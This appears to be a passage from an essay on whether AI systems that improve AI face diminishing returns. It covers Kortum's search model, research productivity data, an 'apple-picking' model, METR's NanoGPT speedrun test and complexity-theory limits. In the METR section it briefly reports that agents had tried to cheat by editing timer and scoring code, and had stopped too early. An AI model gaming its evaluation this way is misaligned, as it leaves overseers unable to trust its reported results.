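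*Innovation as a search process*, a Brown University teaching note on Kortum's model, explains what this means for growth. A draw that beats the record exceeds it by a fraction that averages 1/(θ − 1), or 50% when θ is 3, however high the record is. If researchers keep drawing from the same distribution, successes become rarer and growth falls towards zero. If they learn from each success, so that the whole distribution moves up in proportion to the record, a fixed number of researchers keeps succeeding at a constant rate.

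In the model, capability need not keep up with the record. If c grows in proportion to q^a, the cost of the next record is proportional to q^(θ(1 − a)). When θ is 3 and the record rises a hundredfold, the cost stays the same if a is 1, quadruples if a is 0.9 and rises a thousandfold if a is 0.5. If a is greater than 1, the cost falls. For an AI system that searches for better AI systems, a might be close to 1, because the system being improved also does the searching. Finding a shorter tour of a list of cities doesn't make the searcher better at finding tours, so on such a problem the searcher has to improve for some other reason.

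Other distributions lead to the same balance. If the share of proposals above q is e^(−q), a searcher of capability c needs e^(q/c) draws on average, which again stays constant when q and c rise by the same factor. But doubling capability now reduces the number of draws by a larger factor for harder targets. Raising c from 1 to 2 reduces it from about 22,000 to 148 when q is 10, and from 485 million to 22,000 when q is 20.

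A ceiling on quality has a larger effect. Suppose no score can exceed 100 and proposals are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Getting within one point of the ceiling takes 100 draws on average, and getting within half a point takes 200. A system that halves the shortfall of every proposal gets within half a point in 100 draws. If each new system halves the shortfall again, each further halving of the gap also takes 100 draws. But the gains shrink from half a point to a quarter, then an eighth, so the number of draws per point gained rises without limit.

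Felten's later post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018) explains that chess has such a ceiling. A player that makes no mistakes in half of its games scores at least 50% in those games, even against a perfect opponent, and so at least 25% overall. Its rating is therefore no more than about 200 Elo points below that of a perfect player. Research by Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would rate around 3600. The best programs at the time were rated about 3400 to 3500 and had been gaining 50 points a year.

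### Research effort per improvement

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of various technologies with the research behind it. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth of about 35% a year held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. A doubling in 2014 therefore took about 18 times as much research as one in 1971, an average rise of about 14% from one doubling to the next.

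Chip designers had far better computers at the end of this period than at the beginning. In the model, c rose, but not enough to keep the cost of a doubling constant.

The 18-fold figure depends on which research one counts. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues get an 8-fold rise from their narrowest count across the industry and a 26-fold rise from their broadest. Intel's own research rose 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one firm. Crowding might account for part of the rise, since twice as many researchers may duplicate some of each other's work and achieve less than twice as much. Bloom and colleagues conclude that this could change the size of the decline in research productivity but not its direction. They also find that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields and about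 10% a year for the average firm in their sample, compared with 6.8% for chips.

In all these results, equal percentage gains count as equal improvements. If Bloom and colleagues had instead counted the transistors each researcher added to a chip, they would have found that productivity rose more than 150,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

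The cost of a fixed result can also fall sharply while research gets harder by this measure. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that the original Human Genome Project cost $2.7 billion, while research-grade sequencing today costs less than $500. It attributes the rising effort behind Moore's law to both physical limits and growing unit costs, two causes that are hard to separate.

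Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent challenge to this view in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster still had faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship was fairly steady, but the productivity growth not explained by patents declined. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in Asterisk based on an earlier version of the work, puts the rise in patents per dollar at 50% since 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure there was any rise. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar tripled, counting as breakthroughs those whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The essay's explanation is that markets have become worse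 at rewarding innovative firms, so good ideas now add less to growth.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Kortum's model, in which patents per researcher fall as technology advances. They are weaker evidence about how much effort a search takes on a problem with a fixed score, because a patent can represent an improvement of any size. The market explanation also fits seeds better than chips. Farmers might not buy a better seed, which would hold down average yields even though researchers had succeeded. The explanation seems less able to account for much of the 18-fold rise for chips, since chip density kept growing at its usual rate throughout.

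Adding researchers could compensate for research getting harder. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), automation might increase research output by far more than the growing difficulty reduces it, but it is unclear whether this difficulty is already slowing AI research. Adding a million artificial researchers would speed up progress, but it would not make any single improvement cheaper unless they cost less or searched better than existing researchers.

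### The choice of scale

The main reply to the argument from logarithmic returns is that it relies on an arbitrary choice of units. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, in which a player twice as strong as another has odds of two to one of beating them. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year and are about 5,600 times better after 30 years. Ord concludes that it is unclear whether progress in chess is best described as linear or exponential.

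On the odds scale, the returns to computing in chess still diminish, but much less severely. At 50 points a year, the odds double every 2.4 years. Felten put the growth of computing power at 60% a year, so each doubling of the odds took about three times as much computing power, or about ten times as much if better algorithms contributed equally. That factor stays the same from one doubling to the next, whereas under logarithmic returns each doubling of performance takes a much larger factor than the last.

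Readers had raised a similar objection on the Princeton CITP blog in 2018. Felten agreed that anyone can turn linear growth into exponential growth by changing the scale, and that both scales predict the same results. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One reader replied that we only have a ranking of players from worse to better, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but thought other tasks have natural measures, such as the share of images a system labels wrongly.

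The choice of scale can greatly change the growth rate in Felten's own equation. If intelligence I grows as T log T, which is barely faster than linear, then e^I grows roughly as T^T, which is faster than any exponential, even though the machines and the dates they were designed are the same. Some conclusions are the same on both scales. Ord shows that if a measure reaches infinity in a finite time, so does its logarithm, and in Felten's case neither does.

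The tail model has the same ambiguity. If the quality of proposals follows Kortum's power law, the logarithm of quality follows the exponential distribution. When θ is 3, doubling the number of draws raises the quality of the typical best result by about 26% and its logarithm by a constant amount. The number of draws needed to beat a particular solution is the same whichever scale is used.

We therefore need to choose a scale only when we ask whether the next improvement is as large as the last, not when we ask what it takes to beat an 85-second training run. Thorstad invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to propose measures on which performance has grown exponentially, and the odds of winning at chess would qualify. But he also asks them to show that the ability to design better systems grows in proportion to intelligence on their chosen measure. Chess odds don't meet this second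 condition, because doubling a program's odds of winning doesn't make it any better at designing chess programs.

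## The view that small gains get cheap while large gains stay costly

The first two views treat the remaining improvements as one stock, which a more capable system works through faster or slower. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, divide the stock into improvements that an AI agent can find very cheaply and improvements that it can't find at any cost. They compare the agent to a short robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot soon clears the low branches, and then only the person can pick more.

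Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, wanted to explain why agents kept improving well-studied programs without replacing the people who work on them. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster. Most of these adjusted settings, and Karpathy called them real but not ground-breaking. On the NanoGPT speedrun, a human contributor's new method for updating a model's weights, Muon, cut training time by 21%, while two patches from AI systems saved about 1% each.

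### The model step by step

Each apple is one possible improvement. People can reach every apple, but agents can reach only a share λ of them. Within reach, each kind of searcher finds unpicked apples at a constant rate per dollar, rₕ for people and rₐ for agents. After people have spent xₕ and agents xₐ, the share of apples still on the tree is

λe^(−rₕxₕ − rₐxₐ) + (1 − λ)e^(−rₕxₕ)

The first term counts the low apples, which people and the agent both pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. Each dollar removes a fixed fraction of the apples within reach, so gains shrink for both. The agent's gains reach zero once it has picked all the low apples, while people can continue until no apples are left.

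Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples. People pick at a rate of 0.1 per $1,000, so $1,000 of their time removes about 10% of the apples that are left. Agents pick at ten times that rate.

| Spending | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked by the agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

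The agent gains more than people for the same money until spending reaches about $5,070, when people overtake it. Spending another $5,070 on a second agent run adds a quarter of a percentage point, because the first run found nearly all the gains the agent could reach. Spending another $5,070 on people adds 24 percentage points to their earlier gains.

Someone who can hire both should start with the agent and switch to people well before the curves cross, when the next dollar buys equally many apples from either. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives the amount to spend on the agent:

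(1/rₐ) × ln[λ(rₐ − rₕ) / ((1 − λ)rₕ)]

In the example this is ln 6, or about $1,790. With a budget of $10,000, the other $8,210 goes to people, and the agent and the people together pick 71% of the apples. Without the agent, people would need about $12,260 to pick as many, so the agent saves $2,260, and it saves the same amount on any larger budget. After the agent has finished, each $1,000 of human work still picks about 10% of the remaining apples, so progress jumps once when the agent arrives and then returns to its old rate.

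A more capable agent might work faster or reach higher, and these changes have very different effects.

| Agent | Picked for $1,000 | Most it can ever pick | People overtake it at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 25% | 40% | $5,070 |
| Ten times faster | 40% | 40% | $5,110 |
| Reaches 60% of the apples | 38% | 60% | $9,160 |

Making the agent ten times faster makes the low apples almost free but barely moves the crossing point. When the agent is much faster than people, the crossing point is roughly ln(1/(1 − λ))/rₕ, which doesn't depend on the agent's speed. This is the amount people would spend to pick as many apples as the agent ever can.

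An agent's results also depend on how much work was done before it started. An agent that starts on an untouched problem stops at 40%. If people have already spent $10,000 on the problem, the agent adds only 15 points but brings the total to 78%. If an equally capable agent has already worked on it, a new one finds almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that we can't measure an agent's reach without saying who worked on the problem before it.

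They also sketch a version in which the robot grows by eating the apples, to represent AI systems that improve AI systems. Each generation picks every apple it can reach, and each apple adds β to the next generation's height. If f(λ) is the density of apples at the robot's present height, growth sustains itself when f(λ) × β is greater than 1. This is the same kind of threshold as Yudkowsky's k, but it depends on how many improvements are just out of reach. The condition as written also counts apples that people have already picked at that height, so the real threshold is somewhat higher.

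### METR's test on NanoGPT

In its July test on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated this crossing point, called the expenditure horizon, from one score curve for people and another for agents.

For the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. They recalled that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model, Opus 4.6, estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1%, but for the six records they were well below what the contributors reported. METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58 to correct for this, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

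The effort needed for a given improvement seems to have stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which surprised METR. The contributors said their tools and intuitions had improved but good ideas had become scarcer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Kortum's model gives constant effort under exactly these conditions. METR doubts that the balance would hold over a wider range.

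For the agent curves, METR gave each of six models one long run from record 78. A run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the computing for experiments, and the agent had 32 GPUs, the chips used to train language models. The scaffold kept prompting the agents to continue because they tended to say they were finished too early. Agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task, so METR put the timer and the scoring code in files they couldn't edit. After each run, METR ran more than 40 retests of every version reported as progress and of each of the three best versions from every $500 of spending.

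GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. The other models' horizons ranged from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Opus 4.8 at $3,300. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of work. Cunningham and Shetty had put the reach of agents in March at about a week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another, so even the best result was below their lower figure. However, Record 78 already contained some work by AI systems, which shortens the horizon under Cunningham and Shetty's model.

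METR also recalculated the two best models' horizons using a lower and a higher human price. Dividing each horizon by the price used gives the speedup the agent had reached at that horizon, so these figures also show points on the agents' score curves.

| Human price of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
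| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 gained 0.92% for its first $2,300 and only another 0.02% for the next $7,100. At METR's central price, people would have gained nearly 3% for that $7,100. Opus 4.8's gains leveled off in much the same way, although its last horizon is beyond the $10,000 limit and so rests on the assumption that it would have found nothing more. Both models seem to have run out of easy improvements.

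The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two agents' ideas good enough to merge into the official code. These ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He thought the best was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, and described most of the rest as fiddling with settings. Some of the rejected ideas, such as freezing part of the network just before the finish, relied on being very close to the target score.

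### Whether the crossing point moves

Easy gains could become cheaper under all three views, so falling prices for old scores can't show which view is right. They differ on what happens to the crossing point as models improve. If better systems search more cheaply at every level of difficulty, the crossing point should move outward quickly and then disappear, because agents would beat people at any budget. If the remaining improvements get harder as quickly as systems get better, a new model starting from the latest record should get no further for the same money than the old model did from an earlier record. If the apple-picking view is right, each new model should get further than the last and then stall again.

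If the crossing point kept doubling with each new model, that would mean the apples out of reach were quickly running out. In the worked example, 60% of the apples are out of reach. If each new model halves that share, the crossing point moves outward by the same $6,930 every time. For the crossing point to double each time, the share has to fall from 60% to 36%, then 13%, then 2%.

METR's horizons were longer for the newer models than for the older ones, but they don't establish a growth rate because the series starts at zero and each model had only one run.

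Newer models have since gone much further on a related contest. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested 18 models without internet access on a track of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The models started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the best human entry took 2,600. The results for four of the models come from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, and the first-day shares are calculated from its step counts.

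| Model | Gap to the human record closed in one day | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

Fable 5 closed slightly more of the gap in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three, and then closed as much again over the following week. Outside AI research, newer models also seem to be both faster and able to go further. In its note on metrics, METR quotes a study of simulated cyberattacks by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), who thought newer models had probably gained in both efficiency and depth.

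This counts against the view that better models barely help with the hard part. But the agents were repeating progress that people had already made, and none of them produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5 ended 126 steps short of the human record. Prime Intellect also published no human cost curve, so we can't tell at what point people would have overtaken Fable 5.

An earlier experiment started closer to the record. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents using Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and lowered the best result from the human mark of 2,990 steps to 2,930. By August the human record was 2,600. The apple-picking model predicts a small gain by agents followed by a larger one by humans, which fits these results unless the people behind the later entries relied heavily on agents.

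### Problems with the test

METR's crossing points depend heavily on the human price. Raising the price tenfold, from $1,000 to $10,000, multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 120. At the lowest price, GPT-5.5 ranks ahead of Opus 4.8. METR replies that the order of the models is roughly the same at all three prices and that some measure is better than none. It also notes that the agents' speedup changes much less than the horizon does.

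The central price is probably too low. It leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and the time contributors spent thinking and talking about ideas in general. METR estimates this background work at about 500 hours for one contributor in its appendix, but at several days in the main text. If the larger figure is right, it adds about 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than doubling the 24-hour average the two contributors reported. METR also included the cost of experiments for agents but not for people. This omission matters less, because the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records.

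A better scaffold could improve the agents' results. METR thinks its own was wasteful because the agents ran more experiments than they needed. It argues that cheaper experiments would shift the agents' curves to the left without moving the crossing point much, as with the faster robot in the example. That argument fails if a better scaffold lets agents find improvements they would otherwise never find, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Prime Agent* (2026) compared scaffolds on the speedrun with three different models and found that the differences in final records were small compared with the noise. On a different task, speeding up small programs that run on GPUs, *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that a coordinated team of agents achieved average speedups about a third higher than a standard coding agent with the same underlying models.

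The choice of problem could matter even more. METR picked NanoGPT partly because progress there is regular and cheap to check, and warns that such criteria may make agents look more useful than they are in most AI research. Cunningham and Shetty expect the balance of easy and hard improvements to vary between problems. They think agents will do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, where tests are cheap, and worse at improving the initial training of large models, where testing an idea at full scale can be very expensive. One contest can't establish a crossing point for AI research in general, and METR says it would prefer to test several hard problems.

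Old and recent starting points each have a drawback. When METR started agents from record 12, set in 2024, Opus 4.7 recalled improvements that people had made later, so METR discarded those runs. Starting from record 78 avoided this, but other AI systems had already found some of the easier improvements.

The test also leaves out people who use agents as assistants, although much AI research is now done this way. METR expects people who choose well when to use an agent to do better than either people or agents alone, though one of its earlier studies found that AI assistance can make people less productive. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model. Those working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6.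 The pilot doesn't show how either group would compare with people working alone, because everyone in it had an AI assistant.

### Is the hard part hard, or only hard for current models?

Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as whatever an agent can find. This makes it easy to fit the model to any result, because any improvement that a new agent finds and the old one missed is, by definition, within the new agent's reach. A proper test would require rating the difficulty of improvements before agents look for them. METR's data suggest one way to do this. By the language model's estimates, an original idea on the speedrun took about eight times as much human effort per 1% of speedup as a borrowed one. If an apple's height reflects more than what agents happen to find, new models should take over borrowed ideas before original ones.

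Prime Intellect's runs don't fit this picture very well. Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas, and the best models stood out in how they tested those ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger ones repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made the program worse separately but better together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. In the apple-picking model, every improvement has a fixed height and a value that doesn't depend on the others. If improvements interact, as those pairs did, a patient agent may get further through careful testing alone, without a deeper idea. Cunningham and Shetty describe their model as a simplification of search over a bumpy landscape, in which agents climb nearby hills well but are worse at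 finding distant ones.

Evidence from other kinds of AI research is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The proportional gain was larger on harder tasks, those that take four to eight hours, where the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Test design has no fixed scoring rule, so that failure may be weak evidence about problems like the speedrun.

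A commentary on the essay, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, doubts that experiments in the next year or two can settle the matter, because agents that can't do all of AI research will hit diminishing returns and people will eventually have to take over. This would happen even if a system that could do all of the research could keep improving itself without stalling.

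## What complexity theory proves about improving a solution

People trying to beat a record usually start from the record solution, as METR's agents did on the speedrun. If a good solution always made a better one easy to find, they could keep improving the record until they reached the best possible solution. For whole classes of problems, complexity theorists have proved when this is possible and how the computation required grows.

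Complexity theorists call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that fast methods can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast method can check the evidence for a yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, and each particular list is an instance of the problem. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody had proved it at the start of December 2026. If they are different, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

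### Turning any improvement into the best solution

Schulz, Weismantel and Ziegler (1995), in *0/1–Integer Programming*, studied problems in which each candidate solution is a list of yes-or-no choices. Each choice has a whole-number value, a candidate's score is the total value of the choices marked yes, and fixed rules exclude some candidates. Many packing and routing problems have this form. They proved that if a fast method can improve any valid solution, or correctly determine that no better one exists, it can also be used to find the best solution quickly. This holds even if the method only ever returns the smallest improvement available.

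This is surprising because improvements can be tiny. With 100 choices worth up to a million points each, an improver that adds one point at a time might have to run nearly 100 million times. The method in the proof avoids this by starting with a coarser score. It writes every value in binary with the same number of digits and keeps only the first digit of each. The improver runs on this score until no improvement is left. The method then restores the second digit of every value, and the improver continues from the solution it has reached. This repeats until all the digits are restored.

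Restoring a digit doubles every old value and adds either 0 or 1 to it. No solution beat the current one on the old values, so none beats it when they double. The added digits can put another solution ahead by at most n points, where n is the number of choices. Scores are whole numbers, so each improvement gains at least one point, and each digit needs at most n improvements. Values up to a million have 20 binary digits, so a problem with 100 choices needs at most 2,000 improvements, plus one run per digit to confirm that no better solution is left.

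The theorem needs no unproved assumption. If P and NP are different, it implies that no fast method can improve every non-optimal solution to an NP-hard problem of this kind, because such a method could be used to find the optimum quickly.

The improver in the theorem has to work on the real score and all its coarse versions, but someone working on an old problem has only one score to beat. A fast improver for the real score alone might exist, but it could need an enormous number of tiny steps to reach the highest possible score. If the score is a small whole number, such as a count of satisfied conditions, even gaining one point at a time reaches the maximum quickly, so a fast improver for that score alone would be as impossible as the one in the theorem.

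The theorem is also consistent with a method that easily improves poor solutions and fails only near the optimum. Schulz and colleagues suggest looking for methods that make only special kinds of change. A search using such a method may end with a good solution, but not necessarily the best one.

### Knowing the answer to a neighbouring problem

A searcher might get more help from an optimal solution to a slightly different problem. Computer scientists call using such a solution to find the new optimum reoptimisation. *Reoptimization of Parameterized Problems* (2018) gives the example of an optimal timetable that took great effort to make, after which a small detail changes. The question is whether having the old timetable makes it easy to find the new optimum.

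For many NP-hard problems, having an optimal solution to one instance doesn't make it easy to find one for a slightly different instance, and the usual proof is short. Suppose a fast method could repair an optimal tour of 100 cities whenever one distance changed. We could start with a map on which all 4,950 distances between cities are equal, so that every tour is optimal. We could then change the distances to their true values one at a time, repairing the tour after each change. After at most 4,950 repairs, the tour would be optimal for the real map, so the repair method would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. According to *Finding Optimal Solutions With Neighborly Help* (2019), every problem that researchers had examined in this way was still NP-hard.

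An old optimum can still help a lot if a nearly optimal solution is enough. In the vertex cover problem, for example, a city wants to post guards at as few junctions as possible while having a guard on at least one end of every road. If the city builds one more road, it can keep the old guards and add one at an end of the new road. The result has at most one guard more than necessary. When the best solution needs at least 100 guards, the extra guard adds at most 1%. When it needs fewer, the city can find the best solution by checking every set of up to 99 junctions, which counts as fast in complexity theory but would be far too slow in practice. *Hardness of SetCover Reoptimization* (2025) describes splitting a problem into these two cases as a general technique, and notes that a much faster method can handle the small cases of vertex cover.

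Without the old solution, a simple method is guaranteed to use at most twice as many guards as necessary. Complexity theorists had long known that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two would be NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture was true. The conjecture holds that a certain kind of constraint puzzle is NP-hard to solve even very roughly. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof makes even slightly better approximations NP-hard for many problems. For large vertex cover problems, knowing the neighbouring optimum therefore cuts the error that a fast method can guarantee from almost 100% to 1%.

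A record on an old problem gives less help than this, because usually nobody knows the optimum of any closely related problem. Someone who could choose which related problems to get optimal solutions for might do better. *Finding Optimal Solutions With Neighborly Help* considers the task of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible, so that linked points have different colours. Given the best colourings of two networks, each made by adding one link to the original, an algorithm can quickly find the best colouring of the original.

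### What a smaller error costs

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but for any percentage above zero, a fast method can find a set whose value is within that percentage of the optimum. Computer scientists call this family of methods an approximation scheme.

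The textbook scheme rounds the items' values. Suppose there are 100 items, each light enough to pack on its own, and the most valuable is worth $1 million. The scheme first rounds every value down to a multiple of $100. It then builds a table of the lightest set of items that reaches each possible total value, updating the whole table for each item. The values add up to at most $100 million, so the table needs at most a million entries, and 100 items take about 100 million steps. Rounding loses less than $100 per item, or less than $10,000 in total. The best set is worth at least $1 million, so the error is below 1%.

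To halve the error, the method rounds to multiples of $50. The table then has twice as many entries, and the work doubles to 200 million steps.

This scheme's running time grows with the cube of the number of items, so researchers have looked for schemes whose running time depends only slightly on the number of items and mostly on a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. *A Note on Truly Subquadratic Time FPTAS for Knapsack* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) lists the main results and adds a new one.

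| Year | Power of 1/ε | Cost factor for half the error | Value of this power at 1% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 4 | 16 | 100,000,000 |
| 2004 | 3 | 8 | 1,000,000 |
| 2018 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 63,000 |
| 2023 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 25,000 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 2026 | 1.981 | 3.95 | 9,200 |

The figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors, so a newer method isn't always quicker in practice. But they show that a better method can save more time as the target gets harder. At 1% error, the 1975 figure is about 11,000 times the 2026 one, and at 0.1% it is more than a million times as large.

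Each halving of the error multiplies the running time by four, so ten halvings, which take the error from 1% to about 0.001%, multiply it by about a million. Each halving adds one bit of precision, so the time grows exponentially with the number of bits, as it does in blind search. This is why knapsack can be easy to approximate and still NP-hard to solve exactly. If the values have 20 digits, an exact answer requires an error of less than one part in 10^20, which multiplies the running time by about 10^40.

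Until October 2026, there was a good reason to think that 2 was the lowest possible power. A lower one would have contradicted a hypothesis about how quickly a computer can combine two lists of numbers in a certain way. A related hypothesis concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Simple methods for 3SUM take about n² steps for n numbers, and most experts believed that no method could use a lower power. Then Anthropic obtained a method that takes n^1.9992 steps, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote up in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Others improved the method and applied it to combining lists, and Chen and colleagues used the result for knapsack.

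The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had drafted a blog post two years earlier endorsing the 3SUM hypothesis and two others like it. His first reason was that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. After AI systems refuted all three hypotheses, he published the draft on the blog Computational Complexity as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He also proposed n^1.5 as a possible new limit for 3SUM, while allowing that an AI might beat that too. Repeated failure to find a faster method was weaker evidence that none exists than he and most of his colleagues had thought.

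### Where a random guess is hard to beat

Some problems have no approximation scheme unless P equals NP. One is MAX-3SAT, where the input is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", each about three different variables. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible are satisfied. A random guess fails a clause only if it makes all three parts false, which has probability 1/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A fast method without randomness can guarantee at least that many.

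Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of clauses above 87.5%, such as 87.6%, is NP-hard, even when all the clauses are known to be satisfiable at once. If P and NP are different, no future algorithm whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length can raise the guarantee by even a tenth of a percentage point.

Dana Moshkovitz and Ran Raz showed in 2008 that a method that beats 87.5% by any fixed margin could also decide whether formulas of almost the same order of length can be satisfied completely. On the hardest formulas, the first small gain above a random guess therefore takes nearly as much computation as complete success. In the apple-picking model, by contrast, only large gains take a lot of computation.

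It is less clear than it was how long it takes to decide whether all the clauses can be satisfied. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential-time hypothesis, that this time must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. The new method takes time of about 2^(n log log n / √(log n)), apart from constants and a polynomial factor, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

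The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the unstated constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would not fall to half of n until the formula had about 10^77 variables. Impagliazzo told AFP, in *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences. The method also doesn't contradict Håstad's theorem, because it is still far from running in polynomial time.

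### Problems drawn at random

Håstad's theorem is about the hardest formulas, which may be very different from the ones people want to solve. Mathematicians can avoid this difficulty by studying how well an algorithm does on a typical randomly drawn problem.

Suppose a host has to divide n guests into two rooms, and each pair of guests has a random score, positive or negative, for how well they get on. The host wants to maximize the total score of pairs in the same room minus the total score of separated pairs. Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, a disordered magnet. For large n, a random division scores about zero relative to the optimum. A standard method based on linear algebra scores about 83% of the optimum.

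In 2019 Andrea Montanari described an algorithm that gets within any chosen percentage of the optimum, with a probability that approaches one as n grows. Its running time grows as n², the same rate as the number of pairs of guests, with a constant that depends on the chosen accuracy. The algorithm starts with every guest undecided and moves them all in small steps towards one room or the other.

Montanari's proof assumes that the similarity between pairs of nearly optimal divisions takes every value in a continuous range, so that the algorithm can always take another small step towards better divisions. Physicists expected this to be true, but nobody had proved it when he wrote.

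Other random problems do have such a gap. David Gamarnik has called this the overlap gap property and used it to explain why algorithms stall. One of his examples is finding the largest group of mutual strangers in a large random network of people. If everyone has many acquaintances, a simple greedy method finds a group about half as large as the biggest one. As of Gamarnik's 2021 survey, no fast method was known to do better by a fixed percentage.

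Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan had shown that any two groups above about 85% of the maximum size share either many members or very few. This rules out finding groups of that size with a broad class of algorithms, called stable, whose answers change only a little when the network changes a little. Suppose a stable algorithm could find such groups, and the network's acquaintances were replaced a few at a time until it was completely different. The algorithm's answer would gradually change from the first group to one that shares few members with it, so at some point the two groups would share an intermediate number. But intermediate overlaps are also impossible between groups found at different stages of this process. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later lowered the limit from 85% to 50% for local algorithms, which decide whether to include each person using only the network nearby.

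The overlap gap also means that a group above the threshold can't turn into a very different one of similar size through small changes without passing through smaller groups. A searcher who starts from a record and accepts only improvements will therefore stay near it, even if much better solutions exist elsewhere. Starting from scratch may then be a better use of money than refining the record.

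However, some fast algorithms work despite the gap. Large random systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1 can have the same kind of gap, but Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools for simultaneous equations, solves them quickly. It isn't stable, since changing one equation can change the whole answer, and it uses algebra that a searcher making small changes would never discover. An AI system that finds a better method may therefore get past a barrier that stops all methods of a familiar kind.

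### McDermott's reply to Chalmers

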